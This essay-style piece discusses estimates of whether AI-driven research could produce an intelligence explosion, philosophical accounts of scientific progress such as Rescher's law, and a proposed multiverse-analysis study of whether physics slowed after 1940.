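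In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research it can do per unit of computing power. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both. Without gains in capability, AI research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do, and without gains in efficiency, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

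| | Central estimate of returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency improvement differ by a factor of about ten.

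These calculations describe what would happen if AI took over more and more of the research, but they don't show that this is happening now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% per point since the first coding agents, so the feedback is still too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger. Measuring the index in different units would change both percentages, but the gain would still be below the threshold.

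Cunningham and colleagues also criticise Good, who wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They argue that even full automation isn't enough if returns diminish too steeply or something else holds the research back. AI might also improve one part of the process, such as the efficiency of its own code, until little room for improvement is left there. In that case, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again.

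### The limit set by computing power

The most likely obstacle is computing power, because AI researchers have to test their ideas. If they must run experiments on a similar scale to learn what works in the largest models, a larger workforce would spend much of its time waiting for computers. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let companies train larger models on the same hardware, and experiments may have to grow to match. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

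Nobody knows whether AI experiments must be run at large scale. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More capable AI researchers might also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. But a method that works in small models can fail in large ones, and some improvements, such as the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't account for this obstacle because his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

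Time could also be a limit, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. Progress could still be faster than exponential for a while before settling into exponential growth at a much higher rate than today's.

Slower progress might also be fast by ordinary standards. In one of Forethought's examples, the returns are 0.7 and AI software takes a month to double the first time. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Proving that the returns were below 1 would therefore rule out a self-sustaining explosion, but not a year of very rapid change.

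Without the comparison of past periods, Chollet's case rests on his claim that a self-improving AI would stall unless someone kept giving it more computers. Almost everyone in this debate agrees that discoveries get harder to make. They disagree about whether better software can increase the supply of research on the same hardware faster than the difficulty rises. Good's argument depends on this being possible, which Chollet denies. Present estimates are too close to 1, and too uncertain, to support either argument with confidence, and a slowdown in physics after 1940 would hardly change those estimates.

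## What a fair measure of scientific progress would require

Measuring progress in physics requires a definition of progress. Philosophers disagree about the definition, but most think progress consists of what scientists learn about the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), Ilkka Niiniluoto distinguishes such learning from better funding, training and instruments, which help bring about progress but aren't progress themselves. By that standard, a more accurate clock contributes to progress only when physicists learn something with it.

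### Four accounts of progress

Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* starts with the history of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, J. J. Thomson found electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford added a nucleus, and Niels Bohr and then Erwin Schrödinger revised the model again. Each theory improved on the last, although at least the first four were false, so progress can't simply mean replacing false theories with true ones.

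Karl Popper suggested that later theories come closer to the truth. His definition compared the true and false consequences of two theories, but it turned out to be unable to rank two false theories. Niiniluoto's version treats a theory as a list of possibilities that it leaves open:

closeness to truth = 1 − (a × D_min + b × D_sum)

D_min is the distance between the truth and the nearest possibility on the list, D_sum is a penalty based on the distances of all the possibilities, and a and b are weights. Adding a truth to a false theory can make the theory worse. In one of his examples, a theory says there are 9 or 20 planets. Combined with the true statement that there are 8 or 20, it implies that there are 20, which is further from the truth than the original theory.

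Since nobody knows the whole truth, scientists can only estimate how close a theory is to it, by weighting each possibility by its probability on the evidence. Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from this estimated progress. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, was close to the truth long before geologists thought so. Even a careful survey of experts can report only estimated progress. The philosopher David Miller raised a further objection, which resembles the problem of choosing a scale. Whether a new theory is closer to the truth than the old one or further from it can depend on the language in which scientists state the two theories.

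Alexander Bird equates progress with the accumulation of knowledge. A new belief counts only if it is true and scientists have good evidence for it, so a lucky guess isn't progress. Newton's laws are strictly false, but Bird can count as progress the true statement that they hold approximately. Critics reply that Newton could not have known how good the approximation was, because physicists needed general relativity to work that out.

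Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan preferred to count solved problems. Laudan's measure of a theory adds up the empirical problems it solves, weighted by importance, and subtracts the problems that only its rivals solve and the conceptual difficulties it creates. Scientists can apply this measure without knowing whether the theory is true, because their research tradition defines what counts as a problem and a solution. Bird objects that a false solution to an imaginary problem would then count as progress. Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, so a theory explaining why would have counted as progress. Problems are also hard to count. Calculating the orbit of Mars could be one problem, or infinitely many if each future position is a separate problem.

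*Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén 2021) argues that science progresses when people understand more, which roughly means they can correctly explain and reliably predict more. Understanding doesn't require the evidence that knowledge does. When Einstein explained the jittering of particles in a liquid by the motion of molecules, he added to understanding before he had enough evidence for his explanation to count as knowledge. But Bird points out that the discovery of X-rays in 1895 explained nothing at first. It would count as little progress on this account, even though it was important new knowledge.

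The Standard Model shows how much these differences matter for dates. The table applies each account to it.

| Account | When most of the progress happened | Detection of the Higgs boson in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to truth | 1960s and 1970s, when physicists adopted the theory, despite its mistake about neutrino mass | Little progress for physicists who already accepted the particle |
| Knowledge | Spread over four decades, as experiments confirmed one part after another | A large gain |
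| Problems solved | Mostly the 1970s, less a deduction because the theory doesn't fit with general relativity | One more open question answered |
| Understanding | 1960s and 1970s, when a few quarks explained hundreds of particles | A small gain, because the explanation already existed |

The accounts also disagree about whether the Large Hadron Collider's failure to find further particles counts as progress. Physicists now know that many of the particles they had proposed don't exist within the machine's range, but they understand little more than before.

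These accounts give a reason to choose one way of dating discoveries over another. Someone who agrees with Bird should usually date a discovery to when the evidence for it was found, while someone who cares about understanding should usually date it to when it was explained. This choice can determine whether physics appears to speed up or slow down, so some of the dispute about physics may come from an unstated disagreement about what progress is.

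### Rescher's law

Chollet's picture of exponential effort and linear progress is at least 34 years older than his essay. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed it in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* summarises a later form of the law, knowledge is only the logarithm of the available information. If K is the number of first-rate findings, R the total effort so far and c a constant, the version for research effort is

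K = c × log R + constant

If R grows exponentially at rate n, log R grows by n each year, so K grows by the fixed amount cn.

This law supports Chollet less than it seems to. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to set priorities among research problems, notes that Rescher inferred the logarithm from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. Using the law to show that progress is linear would therefore be circular. Cotton-Barratt reached the same law independently, from assumptions about how the difficulty of problems varies within a field. He expects returns to be higher than the law implies at the start of a field's life and lower near the end.

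Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with total manpower. A logarithmic relationship fitted the data, except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square root fitted better. Chollet's simulation also produced a square root. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors measures progress well, and the count leaves out how much each contributed.

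On Rescher's figures, the same science grows exponentially or linearly depending on how good a paper has to be before it counts. He used the square root of the total number of papers to estimate the number of "important" ones, and the logarithm to estimate the number of first-rate ones. Suppose the total grows 7.5-fold every half-century, which is roughly the long-run rate. The number of important papers then grows 2.7-fold each half-century, which is exponential growth, while the number of first-rate papers rises by the same amount each half-century, which is linear growth.

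*Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) explains why further discoveries cost more. Physicists start from everyday conditions and explore increasingly extreme temperatures, pressures, energies and so on. Once they have made the main discoveries that one generation of instruments allows, they need the next generation, which is more expensive. If Rescher is right, discoveries should come in bursts after new equipment arrives. Wagner-Döbler found that returns fluctuated strongly, in what he took to be cycles. A period could therefore look productive because it happened to include two bursts instead of one.

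Rescher also wanted to measure an idea's importance by how often an ideal account of the subject would cite it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a tool needed for only one job can matter more than a replaceable tool used every day. Real citations are an even worse measure, because authors may cite someone at length to discredit him. Using an ideal account instead doesn't help much, because someone has to decide what is important before writing it.

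### Seven requirements

The faults of the existing measures suggest what a better one would need.

1. State the question. Researchers should say whether they are measuring total progress or research productivity, which account of progress they are using, and how important a discovery has to be to count. Clancy, for example, argues that discoveries of a given size have become harder to make, and explicitly denies that science is ending. Someone who answers him with a rising total is answering a different claim.

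2. Choose the metric and dates before seeing the results. Publishing a plan in advance makes later changes visible. With physics this isn't enough, because everyone already knows roughly when relativity and quantum mechanics appeared. The dates should therefore come from a mechanical rule, such as using every window of certain lengths.

3. Use a stated dating rule for every discovery, so that nobody can date one by theory and the next by observation to suit an argument.

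4. Leave time for people to judge recent work. According to Clancy, about 90% of Nobel awards before the 1970s went to papers less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share was close to half. If that pattern holds, a count made in 2026 would miss roughly half of the eventual winners from 2006. One remedy is to judge every discovery at the same age, so that historians assess a result from 1925 by its standing in 1945 and a result from 1985 by its standing in 2005.

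5. Correct for the length of lists and the coverage of databases. A printed chronology has limited space, and old records have lost many of their references. Two independent lists can show how much is missing. Suppose one historian lists 80 discoveries from a decade, another lists 60, and 40 are on both lists. The second historian found half of the first one's discoveries, so she probably found about half of all of them, which makes the total about 120. If the historians relied on the same textbooks, the true number is higher.

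6. Report every reasonable window and denominator, and show the numerator separately. In scientific papers, the share of citations going to recent work fell mostly because reference lists grew, but in patents the numerator fell too. Among patents that cite research, Clancy found that the average number of citations to papers from the previous five years fell from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015.

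7. Show the uncertainty. It comes from the judges, from gaps in the records, and from the small number of great discoveries. A result that disappears when someone removes quantum mechanics from the list is a result about quantum mechanics.

### Running every defensible choice

Researchers who meet all seven requirements still have many choices to make, and they usually publish the results of one combination with a few checks. In a multiverse analysis, they run every defensible combination and report the full range of results. Steegen and colleagues named the method in 2016. Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method called specification-curve analysis, which plots the results from lowest to highest and shows below the graph which choices produced each one.

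Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, applied the method to a dispute about the disruption index. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that small teams write more disruptive papers than large ones. Petersen's team reported the opposite in 2025. The two studies used different databases and citation periods, treated extreme cases differently and differed on three statistical controls. Two options for each of these six choices give 64 possible studies, of which the two teams had published two. Leibel and Bornmann ran a wide set of plausible combinations and found that small teams were more disruptive, but by so little that they question whether the difference matters in practice.

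If K combinations produce the estimates b₁ to b_K, with an average of b̄, their spread is

V = (1/K) × Σ(b_k − b̄)²

The square root of V is a standard deviation across the choices. Researchers can also calculate the influence of a single choice by changing it in every combination and averaging the effect.

The table illustrates this with the small, invented record of discoveries. It shows the change in points from the earlier half-century to the later one.

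| Divided by | Periods meet in 1940 | Periods meet in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | −11% | +7.5% |
| Square root of the workforce | −72% | −66% |
| Workforce | −91% | −89% |

Moving the dividing line from 1940 to 1950 raises the result by about 9 percentage points on average, while measuring by workforce instead of years lowers it by about 88 points.

The average of all six results is −54%, with a standard deviation of 38 points, but that average is meaningless because it combines two different quantities. The results average −2% in the first row, which measures total progress, and −80% in the other two, which measure research productivity. A multiverse analysis should include only different ways of answering the same question, so researchers have to state the question first.

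The method also can't correct a fault that all the combinations share. If a database is missing references from early papers, a thousand analyses of it could agree and all be wrong. Researchers can tilt the result by including many near-copies of one approach, since each combination usually counts equally.

### A study of physics from 1890 to 2020

A study that met these requirements could be simple in outline. It would test separately whether physicists made less progress per year after 1940 and whether they made less progress per unit of research effort.

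Researchers would first collect discoveries from textbooks, histories, review articles and prize nominations, in several languages and from every branch of physics, including relativity, astrophysics and geophysics. To treat periods alike, they would use sources written about 20 years after each discovery. They would include any discovery that appeared in at least a third of the sources, then repeat part of the work with a stricter threshold to see whether the trend depends on the threshold, as Rescher's law implies.

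Researchers measuring scientific progress would have to decide whether quantum mechanics is one discovery or a dozen. They could largely avoid this problem by grouping discoveries into five-year bundles, 26 in all from 1890 to the end of 2019, and asking judges to compare whole bundles. Splitting one advance into several entries doesn't change what is in a bundle. Comparing bundles also measures the total progress of a period, which Collison and Nielsen's survey could not do.

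Judges would see two bundles at a time and say which represented more progress. Half the judges would be physicists, who know what came of each discovery, and half historians, who know more about what people believed before it. All would get short descriptions of the discoveries, so they wouldn't have to skip any they hadn't heard of. The researchers would randomly assign each judge one of the four accounts of progress. If the four groups produced the same trend, the philosophical disagreement wouldn't matter for this purpose.

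About 2,400 comparisons per bundle would reduce the chance error in its score to roughly 2 percentage points, compared with about 6 for each decade in the 2018 survey. Each comparison involves two bundles, so the total would be about 31,000 comparisons, or 52 from each of 600 judges. The error would be about 4 points for each account of progress separately. The researchers would need to do this twice, once with discoveries dated by theory and once with them dated by observation. Averaging the two results would give each date half the credit.

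Preferences between single bundles show only their order. To estimate sizes, the researchers could ask judges whether one bundle is worth more than two others combined. If judges thought that 1925–29 was worth as much as 1960–64 and 1970–74 together, its score would be the sum of theirs. This assumes that the values of bundles add up, which the researchers could partly test by checking whether judges who prefer A to B also prefer A and C together to B and C together.

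The researchers would then compare scores between adjacent periods of 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, shifting each pair of periods by five years at a time. Of the 52 resulting pairs, seven compare half-centuries, including the pairs that Chollet chose in 2012 and 2017. Using three dating rules and four accounts of progress would give 624 comparisons of total progress. To measure research productivity, the researchers would divide progress separately by the number of physicists, the square root of that number, and inflation-adjusted spending, which would give 1,872 comparisons.

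A fair measure would also require defining a slowdown in advance. One reasonable rule would count a slowdown only if the later period scores lower in at least 90% of the comparisons whose dividing year is within five years of 1940, and if randomly shuffling the order of the bundles produces a result that strong less than 5% of the time.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Less total progress after 1940 under nearly all choices | Physics slowed, as Chollet suggested in 2012 |
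| Equal progress in successive windows of the same length | Progress was linear, as his main argument requires |
| More progress in each later window | Physics accelerated |
| Steady total progress, but less per physicist | Physics became harder without slowing down |
| A different answer for each dating rule or account of progress | The claim is too vague to be true or false |

Such a study could detect fairly fast exponential growth. At 2% a year, each half-century would bring 2.7 times as much progress as the one before, and judges would probably notice. At 0.2% a year the ratio would be only 1.1, too close to the ratio of 1 under linear growth for judges to tell the difference.

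### How close recent studies come

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 meet some of these requirements. Buera and colleagues left time for editors to record recent inventions, and Leibel and Bornmann tested many combinations of choices. Wu and colleagues stated the search rule for their inventory of research on disruptiveness, which started from 1,587 works that cite four well-known papers. They also included studies that report a trend only in passing, which makes the inventory less likely to contain only striking results.

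Two citation studies in that inventory come closest to covering the right dates. Liu and colleagues studied American Physical Society papers. Deng and colleagues (2025) used 90 million papers from 1900 to 2020 to measure two kinds of disruption, how far a paper displaces earlier work and how far later work displaces the paper. The distinction is useful because a discovery that nobody has replaced may be either very good or the last one in a dying field. Both measures decline over time. But both studies depend on citations, and neither includes people's direct judgments of how much a discovery mattered.

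Language models could now do much of the tedious work, such as reading old journals in several languages and recording their references. They would be less useful for judging progress, because they were trained on the same histories of physics that everyone else reads. Agreement among many models would therefore add little evidence beyond one model's answer.

### What the study could not settle

Judging discoveries at the same age reduces hindsight but doesn't remove it. A physicist assessing quantum mechanics as it stood in 1945 still knows that it later led to the transistor. A strict 20-year rule would also undervalue general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few physicists worked on it in 1935, and it became important to astronomy only decades later. But a judgment made today would draw on 90 more years of evidence for general relativity than for a discovery from 2005. Results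 for the years after about 2000 would be provisional in any case, and someone would have to reassess those years around 2040.

Adding more judges wouldn't make up for the short historical record. The 130 years contain fewer than three separate half-centuries, so the 52 pairs of windows reuse the same discoveries and are far from 52 independent tests. If relativity and quantum mechanics arrived close together partly by luck, even perfectly accurate scores couldn't show whether the pace of physics had really changed.

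The scores would also have no natural unit. Giving a bundle the sum of two other bundles' scores is a convention. The researchers could fit the same judgments by exponentiating the scores and multiplying them instead of adding, much as ExpElo fits the same chess results as Elo.
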